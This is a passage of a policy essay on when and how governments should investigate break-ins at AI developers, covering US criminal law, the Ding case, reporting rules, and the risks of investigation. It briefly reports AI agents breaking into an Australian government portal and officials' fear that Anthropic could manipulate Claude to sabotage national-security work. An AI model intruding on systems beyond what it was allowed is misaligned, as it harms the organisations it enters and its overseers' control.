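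The amount of evidence investigators need should depend on what they want to do with it. An unexplained login from abroad is enough to justify reading the logs. So is a flaw like the one Hacktron found, even if nobody suspects an intrusion, because someone may already have used it. Searching an employee's home requires much more evidence, as does publicly accusing a government, which can't easily be taken back. The suspected Chinese access to Mythos justified asking Anthropic who had received the model, but the public evidence was too weak for anyone outside the government to conclude that China had accessed it.

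### A leak of discussions without weights

The Cathedral test is a good way to check the whole argument, because the testers reportedly found a way to reach staff discussions but not the weights. Suppose a foreign intelligence service had done the same and Anthropic had discovered it. The Pentagon has apparently considered a case like this. Inc. Russia cites a source close to Cathedral who says its co-founder Gavin Kliger took part in Pentagon discussions about what would happen if a foreign state got access to a leading Silicon Valley developer's research.

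If the spies had seen only salaries and sales contacts, the case for a large investigation would be weak. Anthropic and its staff would bear most of the harm, although the FBI might want to warn engineers whom a foreign service could now try to recruit. Anthropic's complaint that Cathedral exaggerated the consequences for national security would be fair.

If the messages described unfixed flaws in other companies' software, the leak would easily justify a government investigation. The victims would have no ties to Anthropic, Anthropic would have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and an agency could warn the software's makers. Messages about training methods are an intermediate case. A rival state could use the methods to build better models, but Anthropic would be harmed first and already has good reason to protect them.

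At the start, nobody knows which of these cases it is. Finding out takes access logs, to show which channels and transcripts the intruder opened, and people who can judge what the messages reveal. A leak of discussions therefore justifies at least this first inquiry, and the result should decide whether anything bigger follows. The inquiry can't wait for attribution, because if the intruder read about a software flaw, the software's maker needs to know within days, whoever the intruder was working for.

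## What forms an investigation can take and what the law requires

A developer that finds an intruder can call the FBI and hand over its logs. If it doesn't call, or hands over too little, what investigators can do depends on the kind of inquiry. The United States has five main kinds.

| Inquiry | Who runs it | What starts it | What it can compel | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | FBI and federal prosecutors | Evidence of a crime | Documents by subpoena, devices and accounts by warrant | Charges and trial evidence |
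| Counterintelligence | FBI, with the intelligence agencies | Suspicion of foreign spying | Some records without a judge, surveillance with a secret court's order | Usually nothing |
| Independent review | A board of officials and outside experts | A serious incident | Nothing, under the board that worked until 2025 | A detailed report |
| Congressional | A committee | Its members' interest | Testimony and documents by subpoena | Hearings and reports, minus classified parts |
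| Regulatory | Privacy, consumer or securities regulators | A breach notice, a complaint or a suspected violation | Documents, and sometimes fines | Penalties and settlements |

### Two criminal laws

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by accessing it without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. It covers a foreign hacker who copies model weights, but not most insiders who do the same. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court decided that people exceed their access only if they enter parts of a system that are closed to them. An engineer who is allowed to open a file therefore does not break this law by copying it for a foreign intelligence service.

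Someone who steals an AI developer's trade secrets has probably broken the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which contains two offences. Theft of trade secrets carries up to ten years in prison per count, and prosecutors must show that the thief meant to benefit someone other than the owner and knew the theft would harm the owner. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years, and prosecutors must show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, a body it controls or its agent.

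Both offences cover only trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because it is secret and that the owner has taken reasonable measures to protect. If a developer lets all its engineers read nearly everything, the defence can argue that its measures were not reasonable.

### The Ding case

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 to write software that helped graphics chips run AI work efficiently in its data centres. His job gave him lawful access to confidential documents about those data centres. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began uploading them to a personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022. He copied text from Google's files into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. By 2 May 2023 he had uploaded more than 1,000 files.

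The files described Google's own AI chips, its systems of graphics chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. These secrets covered the hardware and software for training and running models, not model weights.

Three weeks after the first upload, the head of a Chinese start-up called Rongshu began emailing Ding about a job as chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month. Ding spent five months in China and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build software for managing AI supercomputers. He did not tell Google about either company.

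Google first noticed Ding's uploads on 2 December 2023, when he uploaded more files while he was in China. He told a company investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier files. Later that month he downloaded those files to his own computer, booked a one-way flight to Beijing and resigned.

Around 29 December, Google learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It suspended his access and searched the history of his network activity only after learning this, and found the uploads, the oldest of which was 19 months old. Security cameras showed another employee scanning Ding's badge on three days when Ding was abroad. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight, and a week later got a second warrant, for his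 online accounts.

A grand jury charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of trade-secret theft. In February 2025 prosecutors obtained a new indictment with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, according to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*. Ding asked the judge, Vince Chhabria, to dismiss the espionage charges because no foreign government had sponsored the theft. Chhabria refused because the thief's intention is enough and the statute "requires no such government interaction", as Courthouse News quotes him.

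On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial, the jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts. In the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official calls the verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

On 20 August, less than seven months after Ding was convicted, Judge Chhabria acquitted him on the seven espionage counts and let the seven theft convictions stand. Ding took the files between May 2022 and April 2023, and the espionage counts failed because the evidence linking him to the Chinese government came from the following autumn and winter. It included an application to a state talent programme, slides praising national AI policy, and a memo about selling to public bodies. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), the judge wrote that Ding had by then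 developed at most "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". There was no sign that his Chinese colleagues worked for the state or that he meant to give officials the secrets. The lawyers Adams and Brown (2026), in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, add that a defendant's ineptitude can weaken the proof of such an intention.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The maximum was ten years on each count, but NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for a "systematic" theft. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. Ding must also pay Google's losses of about $189,000 and a fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller,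 2026) gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives it as $25,000. Ding is appealing his conviction, and the Justice Department is appealing the acquittal.

Feith's September testimony to Congress still described Ding as convicted of economic espionage. Anyone who cites the case as proof that China's government steals AI secrets should now add that a judge found the evidence of economic espionage insufficient. The case is much better evidence of what a criminal investigation can do when the suspect lives in California. The FBI recovered the files, and the court established what he took and how. But more than two and a half years passed between the first search and the sentence, which was too slow to warn other companies.

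### Why a hacker abroad is harder to prosecute

A foreign hacker is harder to investigate and prosecute than an insider like Ding. Google knew Ding's name and had his laptop, badge records and signed statement, and a judge could authorise a search of his home. With a foreign hacker, investigators start from an IP address that probably belongs to someone else's computer. Much of the evidence is on servers in countries that may not cooperate, and even with a perfect case, prosecutors have to wait until the suspect travels to a country that will hand him over.

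Another recent case led to both a prosecution and sanctions. Peter Williams, an Australian executive at the American defence contractor L3Harris, stole eight zero-days, attacks on flaws for which no fix existed. The State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) connects the thefts with Operation Zero, a Russian broker whose advertised customers include the Russian government. Williams pleaded guilty in 2025, according to Arab News' *US imposes cyber-related sanctions on Russian, UAE individuals and entities* (2026), and the United States sanctioned the broker.

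Those sanctions, in February 2026, were the first under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023. *What Every Multinational Should Know About*, a note on the sanctions by the law firm Foley & Lardner, explains that lawsuits and prosecutions often fail when the thieves or those who profit are overseas. The State Department used the same law on 19 October against Ding's company Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three firms linked to it.

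Officials can impose sanctions without convincing a jury, so the people they name have had less chance to challenge the evidence. The State Department says MiraclePlus bought a stake in Zhisuan. MiraclePlus denies investing and says it had no warning, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified countermeasures, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

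### Counterintelligence work

The FBI's counterintelligence agents can begin with much less evidence than prosecutors need. Under guidelines the attorney general issued in 2008, they can open an "assessment" without any evidence of wrongdoing if they have a proper purpose, such as countering foreign spying. At that stage they can check public and government records and interview people who agree to talk. A preliminary investigation requires information or an allegation that something may be wrong, and a full investigation requires an "articulable factual basis". An unexplained login from abroad would probably justify a preliminary investigation.

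FBI agents can use national security letters to get names and billing records, but not the contents of messages, from phone, internet and financial companies without asking a judge. To read messages or listen to calls under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, they must show a secret court that the target is probably a foreign power or its agent. A broader power to demand business records from any company lapsed in March 2020. Agents who want a developer's access logs therefore generally need its consent or a subpoena from a criminal case, which is one reason the FBI puts so much effort into good relations with companies.

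The agencies have these powers, but they have no counterintelligence framework for AI like the one for quantum computing. Executive orders directed the FBI and the intelligence agencies to protect quantum research from foreign spies. According to Defense One, Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, told the House Intelligence Committee in July that many individual states are not well equipped to respond to Chinese spying either.

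Feith proposes two ways to fill the gap. The intelligence agencies, working with the FBI and several departments, would lead a permanent effort to identify which companies have become important and how China is trying to get at them. The leading AI developers would also make a "security compact" with the government, agreeing to meet serious standards for monitoring, privileged access and suppliers in return for classified warnings, help with investigations and vetting, and fast coordination after an incident. Feith does not say whether a developer could refuse, or what would happen if it signed and then failed to meet the standards.

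The White House has an AI task force, but it leaves out CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, according to Geller (2026) in *As the White House touts its AI task force*. Experts told Geller the task force could have trouble working with the operators of power grids and similar services. CISA would also receive many of the reports described below.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

American plane crash investigators find out what went wrong and publish it, but they have no power to punish anyone. In 2021 President Biden ordered the creation of a similar board for cyber incidents. CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB)* describes a board of government and private-sector members who would review significant incidents and send recommendations to the secretary of homeland security and the president. The board had no subpoena power, so it depended on companies to cooperate. Some members worked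 for competitors of the companies it studied and had to recuse themselves from those reviews.

Its best-known report, from spring 2024, concerned a 2023 Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service. This was separate from the Russian intrusion that Microsoft disclosed in January 2024. The Chinese intruders used a Microsoft signing key from 2016 to forge login tokens. They read the mail of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The State Department spotted the intrusion because it paid for more detailed logs than most customers had.

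The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and blamed "a cascade" of Microsoft's avoidable errors. It also corrected Microsoft's public account of how the intruders got the key. Microsoft had published a likely explanation in September 2023 and admitted to the board in November that it was wrong, but didn't change the published version until March 2024, as the board was finishing its review. A prosecutor pursuing hackers in China would have had no particular reason to find this error, and Microsoft had a reason not to expose it in a review of itself.

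On 20 January 2025, the first day of Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB). Its memo, quoted in The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*, referred to "eliminating the misuse of resources". Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) notes that the dismissals also covered a separate AI Safety and Security Board. The CSRB was then studying Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies, and Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security* argues that the dismissals derailed that work. Four senators asked the department to bring the board back, according to *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity* (2025), from Sen.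 Mark Warner's office. The board appears to have had no members since the dismissals.

Congress may replace it. In September 2026 Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). The president would appoint five members for five-year terms, with the Senate's consent and no more than three from one party. They could subpoena witnesses but would not assign fault or liability. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* adds that the board would have to publish its findings and would run a voluntary, anonymous system for reporting near misses. In November a bipartisan group also proposed a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

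Markey's bill would fix the old board's main weaknesses, because members would have subpoena power and no single department could dismiss them by memo. But he wrote it mainly to address break-ins by AI agents, and it covers incidents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure. It is unclear whether a foreign intelligence service reading Anthropic's Slack would qualify.

### Congress and the regulators

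A congressional committee doesn't need a crime or a complaint to start an inquiry. It can subpoena a developer's executives and question them under oath, though enforcing a subpoena against someone who resists can take years. The committee's members, who are politicians, choose what to investigate.

The joint report on Chinese AI models that two House committees published in November 2026 gives an idea of how such an inquiry works. For seven months, the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and the company behind the coding tool Cursor. They also received classified briefings and met agencies, companies and academics behind closed doors. The report has a classified annex. Its recommendations come under five headings:

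- build an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models
- find out which models American organisations are running
- share threat information and strengthen defences
- impose costs on illicit extraction, which mainly means distillation
- set durable rules and work with allies.

The third would help a developer under attack. None of the five is about investigating break-ins at developers, which was not the committees' subject.

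Each regulator investigates a break-in under the law it enforces. The South Korean privacy regulator is investigating the Cathedral break-in because it exposed Korean accounts, and is not particularly interested in Anthropic's training methods. The US Federal Trade Commission can demand documents from a company it suspects of misleading customers about security. The European Commission's AI Office has had the broadest powers over AI developers themselves since August 2026. It can require information, evaluate a model and fine its developer.

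Officials had an obvious reason to use powers like these when developers' own AI agents broke into other organisations in 2026. But Johnson reports that OpenAI and Anthropic largely controlled the investigations and what the public learned from them. Outside groups such as METR and Redwood Research took part on terms the companies set. In June, OpenAI's agents broke into a statistics portal used by the Australian government's social services agency. OpenAI found out in August and, according to Australia's prime minister, told his government on 10 September by writing to a general email inbox.

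Officials can also apply pressure without opening an investigation, as the White House did when it used its export restrictions on Anthropic to demand a full list of who had received Mythos.

### What developers must report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American law to make AI developers report safety incidents. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Accessing, copying or changing model weights without authorisation counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Large developers must also publish how they protect unreleased weights, and they face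 penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act will allow only 72 hours to report an incident once it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered any theft of weights that clearly increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Amendments in 2026 brought the definitions close to California's, including the requirement of an injury.

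The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it presumes to be those trained with more than 10^25 operations, to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. The definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. Copying a file is none of these. But the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, gives developers five days to send a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, expressly including the exfiltration of weights. A developer could argue that the five-day deadline applies only if the breach also meets the Act's own definition, but that argument would be weak coming from a company that signed a code naming the theft of weights.

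The American rule for critical infrastructure would have the widest reach. A 2022 law requires CISA to write a rule under which companies in important sectors must report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline for finishing it, and then aimed for May 2026. No company has to report under the law until a final rule takes effect. The proposal does not single out AI developers, but it would cover most large information-technology companies. Reportable incidents would include a serious loss of confidentiality and any unauthorised access through a compromised cloud or data-hosting supplier, which is how most known intruders got into AI developers' networks. Break-ins by testers the owner has invited would be exempt.

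To protect investors, a rule the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 requires a listed company to describe a material cyber incident in a public filing within four business days of deciding that it is material. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay. "Material" means roughly that a reasonable investor would consider the incident important. The attorney general can postpone the filing if it would put national security or public safety at substantial risk, first for 30 days, then for another 30, and in extraordinary national-security cases for 60 more. That delay could be valuable after a state intrusion, because the intruder can learn from a public filing that he has been noticed. The rule applies to Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, but not to private companies.

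Two older reporting duties can also apply. Under EU data protection law, a company has 72 hours to tell the authorities about a breach of personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A Pentagon contractor that holds sensitive military information also has 72 hours to report an intrusion that affects that information.

### Three break-ins, and who would hear of them

Suppose a foreign service copies the weights of a leading model, but nobody can see any harm yet. In a second case, the service reads only a developer's staff chat. In a third, the developer finds odd logins that suggest an intruder but can't establish that anyone got in.

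| Rule | Weights copied | Staff chat read | Break-in suspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act and code | Yes, for signatories: AI Office, 5 days | Probably not | No |
| Critical-infrastructure rule, once final | Probably: CISA, 72 hours | Probably: CISA, 72 hours | Only once the developer reasonably believes it happened |
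| Securities rule, listed companies | If material: public filing, 4 business days | Seldom material | No |
| EU data protection law | No | If it exposes personal data: privacy authority, 72 hours | No |

In the first case, an unlisted American developer that had signed the European code would have to tell EU authorities within five days, but might not have to tell the US federal government. If it hadn't signed, it might not have to report to anyone. Both state laws require developers to report stolen weights only after the theft has hurt someone, when a warning is much less useful. The legislators presumably wanted to avoid many minor reports, but thefts of a leading model's weights are unlikely to be common.

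In the second case, until the critical-infrastructure rule is in force, what the developer has to report depends mainly on the personal details in the chat. If the intruder saw a European employee's salary and home address, the developer would probably have to tell a privacy authority within three days. But if he saw a training method worth eight months of progress, or an unfixed flaw in software that millions of people use, none of these laws would require the developer to tell the government. It could report the flaw to the software's maker, as most developers would, but it wouldn't have to say that a foreign service had already read about it.

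The law does not require anyone to report a mere suspicion of an intrusion. That is reasonable for most companies, which see odd logins every day, and requiring them to report every one would overwhelm the FBI. But agents can open an assessment on suspicion alone, and the other victims who could confirm it may each have seen odd logins of their own. Under current law, the FBI learns of these logins only if a developer chooses to report them.

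## What government investigation can cost

A developer that reports odd logins to the FBI can't control what happens next. Agents may want more logs than it offered, a lawsuit may follow, and officials who already dislike the company may find something to use against it. Government investigation is justified only if its benefits outweigh risks like these, most of which depend on who runs the inquiry and under what rules.

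### Pressure on a company in dispute with the government

In a contract dispute in February 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which required military contractors to cut ties with it. Governments had historically reserved that label for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026).

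The officials argued that they couldn't depend on a supplier that might interfere with its own product. An Anthropic executive had alarmed the Pentagon and its main contractor by raising concerns about the use of Claude in an overseas military mission, according to a court opinion quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback*. The government also argued that Anthropic could keep a back door into models it had delivered, and complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

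Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled on 27 August that the Defense Department's designation of Anthropic as a supply risk was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. She found that Anthropic had no back door into models in national security systems. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed forcing Anthropic to supply its technology, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage.

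An appeals court in Washington took the opposite view on 25 September, ruling 2–1 on a parallel designation under a different law. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude to stop it from doing national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, which the administration opposed on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). But Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

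The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic didn't involve a break-in, but it shows how an investigation of one could go wrong. Mondaq reports that an internal Pentagon memo cited Anthropic's engagement with the press as the basis for raising the company's risk level. An investigator who traces what an intruder read in a developer's Slack will also see what its staff say about the administration in private, which is probably much harsher than what the company says publicly.

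The export controls of June 2026 are closer to an investigation, since officials would not lift them without a full list of who had received Mythos. According to The Spokesman-Review, officials said they asked Anthropic on a Friday morning to send technical experts to Washington, but that the experts didn't arrive until Sunday night. Anthropic said its senior technical staff had met officials by video throughout the weekend. One official also claimed that the company had not complied with a voluntary testing regime. But the order creating that regime was less than two weeks old and gave officials 60 days to work out the process, so it is unclear what Anthropic had failed to do.

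The officials may still have been sincere. The CIA and the National Security Agency wanted the controls, and FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* reports that the administration lifted them a few weeks later, after the two sides agreed on guardrails. If the administration had only wanted to hurt the company, it could have kept the controls in place.

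Courts offer some protection against misuse. Lin suspended the first designation within a month. But the second remained in force, and Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Courts can do little about the opposite abuse, when the government declines to investigate a company it likes, because there is no inquiry to appeal against.

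The simplest safeguard is to separate investigators from the officials who buy from or regulate the developer, and to bar those officials from using the findings. The developer should also see the evidence and be able to respond before anyone penalises it. Lin found that the Pentagon's assessment rested on a misunderstanding of Anthropic's technology that the company could have "readily dispelled" if asked.

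### Less looking and less writing down

American companies that suffer a break-in often call a lawyer first. The lawyer hires the technical investigators so that the company can claim legal privilege, the right to keep communications with its lawyers out of court. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods drew on more than sixty interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend security improvements, limited who in the company could see the findings, and sometimes wanted no written report. The people repairing the network could therefore know less about the break-in than the lawyers did.

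Companies have reason to be careful about what their employees write down. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission sued SolarWinds and its security chief, accusing them of misleading investors, and quoted employees' internal messages about the company's weaknesses. A judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024, and the commission dropped the rest in November 2025. A security engineer who followed the case might now raise a problem by phone instead of in writing. But if the law made frank internal messages unusable as evidence, a company could lie to its investors and shield the proof by keeping it in internal chat.

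Aviation deals with this problem by separating learning from punishment. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American plane crashes, and by law the parties to a lawsuit for damages can use the underlying facts but not the board's conclusions about the cause. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before it shares the lessons. The aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. In Denmark, a 2001 law allowed air traffic controllers to report mistakes confidentially and without punishment. According to Naviair, the country's air traffic control company, reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Controllers were presumably reporting more of their mistakes rather than making more.

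The comparison with aviation is imperfect because a developer can hide a break-in, or fail to look for one, whereas an airline can't hide a crash. Promising not to punish a pilot removes most of his reason for silence, since he mainly fears losing his licence. Immunity from fines would not remove a developer's main fear, which is losing customers, so confidentiality would help more.

In the invented example used earlier to compare silence with reporting, investigating and reporting an intrusion saved everyone a combined $53 million. Suppose developers find six of every ten intrusions but report only two, which saves $106 million. If the government then makes them report everything they find, and fear of blame leads them to look less and find only three, the saving still rises to $159 million. Compulsory reporting would do harm overall only if fear cut the number they find below two. But if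 developers reported everything and kept finding six, the saving would be $318 million, so compulsion without protection from blame achieves only a quarter of the possible improvement.

The 2022 law on reporting by critical infrastructure already includes much of this protection. Once its reporting rule takes effect, regulators won't be able to punish a company based on its report alone, and the report can't be used in lawsuits or released through public-records requests. The law doesn't protect the original evidence, such as the company's own logs, so a regulator who suspects negligence can still use it to build a case.

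### Another place to steal the secrets from

An agency that investigates break-ins at five developers may end up holding details of each one's security flaws, network plans and training methods. A spy could then get all of this by breaking into the agency once, instead of breaking into all five developers.

Agencies have lost material of this kind before. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, widely believed to be Chinese, had taken the background investigation records of 21.5 million people from its personnel office. In January 2024 someone broke into an online tool CISA used to collect chemical plants' assessments of their own security weaknesses. CISA found no evidence that the intruder had copied anything, but warned the plants that the intruder might have had access. In 2025 the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, disclosed a break-in at a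 website it uses to manage contracts. SC Media's *US intelligence site breached* reports that the break-in affected companies' proprietary technology and information about Digital Hammer, a CIA programme that develops miniature sensors and hidden surveillance tools, among other things (The Washington Times, 2025).

On 24 November 2026 the New York Times reported that hackers had broken into a system that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) use to analyse public information. Officials have confirmed little of the story. WPXI's *Hackers breach CIA’s unclassified computer system* (2026) reports that an ODNI official said there had been "no disruptions to critical capabilities or classified systems". The CIA declined to comment.

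The rest comes from anonymous officials and others. They told Volz, Pager and Barnes that the intrusion had exposed some unclassified material (*US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information*). Unnamed sources also said that it affected the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and that the hackers seemed to have used the AI tool ARTEX. Early clues pointed to China, but Volz cautioned that the investigation was "in very early stages", according to Defence24's *CIA and ODNI intelligence systems hacked* (2026). Nobody has publicly explained how the hackers got in or whether they copied anything. The break-in reportedly happened several weeks before the news came out (IBTimes UK, *CIA Hack Exposes System Used by US Spies To Track Social Media*).

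A developer's evidence might not be safe even on classified systems, although those systems held in these cases if the accounts are right. In 2016, the CIA's own hacking tools were stolen from a closed network. MIT Technology Review's *Theft of CIA hacking tools spotlights the spy agency’s “lax” security* (2020) describes an internal report in which the CIA estimated the loss at up to 34 terabytes, or about 32 copies of the model with 1.05 trillion parameters. The elite hacking unit had focused on building weapons and did not monitor who used its network. The CIA admitted in the report that it might never have noticed the theft if WikiLeaks had not published the tools. A court later convicted a former employee, Joshua Schulte.

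A second government or a criminal group could steal the government's copy of material taken in an intrusion, even though that copy makes little difference to the original intruder, who already has the material. Investigators can avoid making most copies by reading sensitive material at the developer's office. If they must keep a file, they can store it offline and set a date for deleting it. Working at the developer's office is slower. The developer could also tamper with evidence it keeps, so investigators should record cryptographic hashes of the logs on the first day to detect later changes.

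### Suspicion of people by their origin

An investigator who suspects China but has no individual suspect may be tempted to start with employees born there. The US Justice Department tried something similar on a national scale when it launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and trade-secret theft for the Chinese government. According to *Testimony of John C. Yang* (Yang, 2026), in 2020 a senior official directed all 94 US attorneys' districts to bring such cases, with no apparent reason to think that each district had any. A prosecutor who must bring a case but has found no spy may charge someone with a lesser offense.

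That is largely what happened to academics, many of whom faced charges over undisclosed ties to Chinese institutions. Yang cites a 2021 review of 77 of the initiative's cases, which found charges under the Economic Espionage Act in only 19. The list also included many cases of hacking and illegal exports, so his claim that the vast majority were paperwork cases goes too far.

He also cites research by the law professor Andrew Chongseh Kim on everyone charged under the Economic Espionage Act. People of Chinese descent made up 17 per cent of defendants between 1996 and 2009 and 52 per cent since then. Chinese spying probably increased too, so the outcomes of the cases are better evidence of bias than the change in who was charged. Defendants of Asian descent were twice as likely as others to be acquitted, have all charges dropped, or plead guilty only to a false statement and get probation.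 If prosecutors had demanded equally strong evidence against everyone, cases against both groups should have failed about equally often.

One of Yang's examples predates the initiative. In 2014 federal agents accused Sherry Chen, a government hydrologist, of spying for China. Part of the case against her was that she said she had last seen a former classmate in 2011, when it was actually 2012. Prosecutors dropped all the charges, but her department tried to dismiss her anyway, and she did not win a settlement until 2022.

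Investigating some scientists can frighten others. In *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and found that 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the United States. The most worried scientists may have been the most likely to respond, so the true shares could be lower. But even a modest number of departures would hurt AI developers, which hire from the same group, and some of those who left would lawfully take their knowledge to China.

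The initiative did catch real thieves. In 2021 juries convicted Xu Yanjun, the Chinese intelligence officer arrested in Belgium, and Xiaorong You, a chemist who stole secret formulas for the coatings inside drink cans. The Justice Department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, said his review had found genuine security concerns behind the cases, but that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias. At the House hearing in June 2026 where Yang testified, David Shedd called for more economic espionage prosecutions. According to Small Wars Journal, the committee's chairman cited Eileen Wang, a Californian mayor who had pleaded guilty to acting as an illegal agent of China.

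These convictions are good evidence that China recruits people in America, which Yang doesn't dispute. They don't support choosing suspects by ancestry, because the strongest cases rested on what the defendants did. Foreign intelligence services also seek people who have access, whatever their ancestry. Peter Williams, who sold zero-days to a Russian broker, was Australian.

An inquiry at a developer should therefore begin with the logs instead of the staff list, and investigators should record the conduct that led them to each employee they question. An outside reviewer could later check whether suspicions of Chinese-born staff had proved wrong more often than suspicions of others. The argument over the China Initiative isn't over. The House's 2025 spending proposals asked the Justice Department to revive the initiative's policies. Negotiators had removed the wording by January 2026, according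 to the Asian American Scholar Forum's *Coalition of Over 80 Asian American Advocacy Organizations* (2026).

### Users, contractors and foreign governments

An investigator may want to read users' conversations to establish which ones an intruder has read. A dissident whose asylum claim a foreign service has already seen would then have a second government reading it. This is usually unnecessary, because access logs show which accounts the intruder opened, and the developer can warn those users itself. If investigators need the contents, for instance to learn what a spy was looking for, they should have to get a warrant for particular accounts.

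Security contractors can have a conflict of interest, because a company that finds flaws in developers' networks and also sells protection to the government earns more if officials are frightened. Cathedral, which has federal contracts, is in this position, and one of its founders worked on the Pentagon's legal fight with Anthropic. If the government had hired Cathedral to investigate a real intrusion at Anthropic, Anthropic would not have trusted the result. But few companies have the necessary skills, and most of them sell to governments, so banning every company with a conflict could leave no one to do the work. It would be enough to make contractors disclose their clients and to bar them from investigating any developer they have recently tested, sold to or fought in court.

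When an investigation ends in a public accusation, the accused state may retaliate. After American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking in May 2014, China suspended its participation in a joint working group on cyber issues, one of the few places where the two countries discussed the problem. But public blame may also have helped. In September 2015, with the United States threatening sanctions, China agreed not to use hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The security company FireEye found that break-ins by the Chinese groups it tracked had fallen sharply since mid-2014. Investigators can reduce the risk of retaliation by naming the responsible state only to the government, which can then decide whether to accuse it publicly.

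### Terms that both sides could accept

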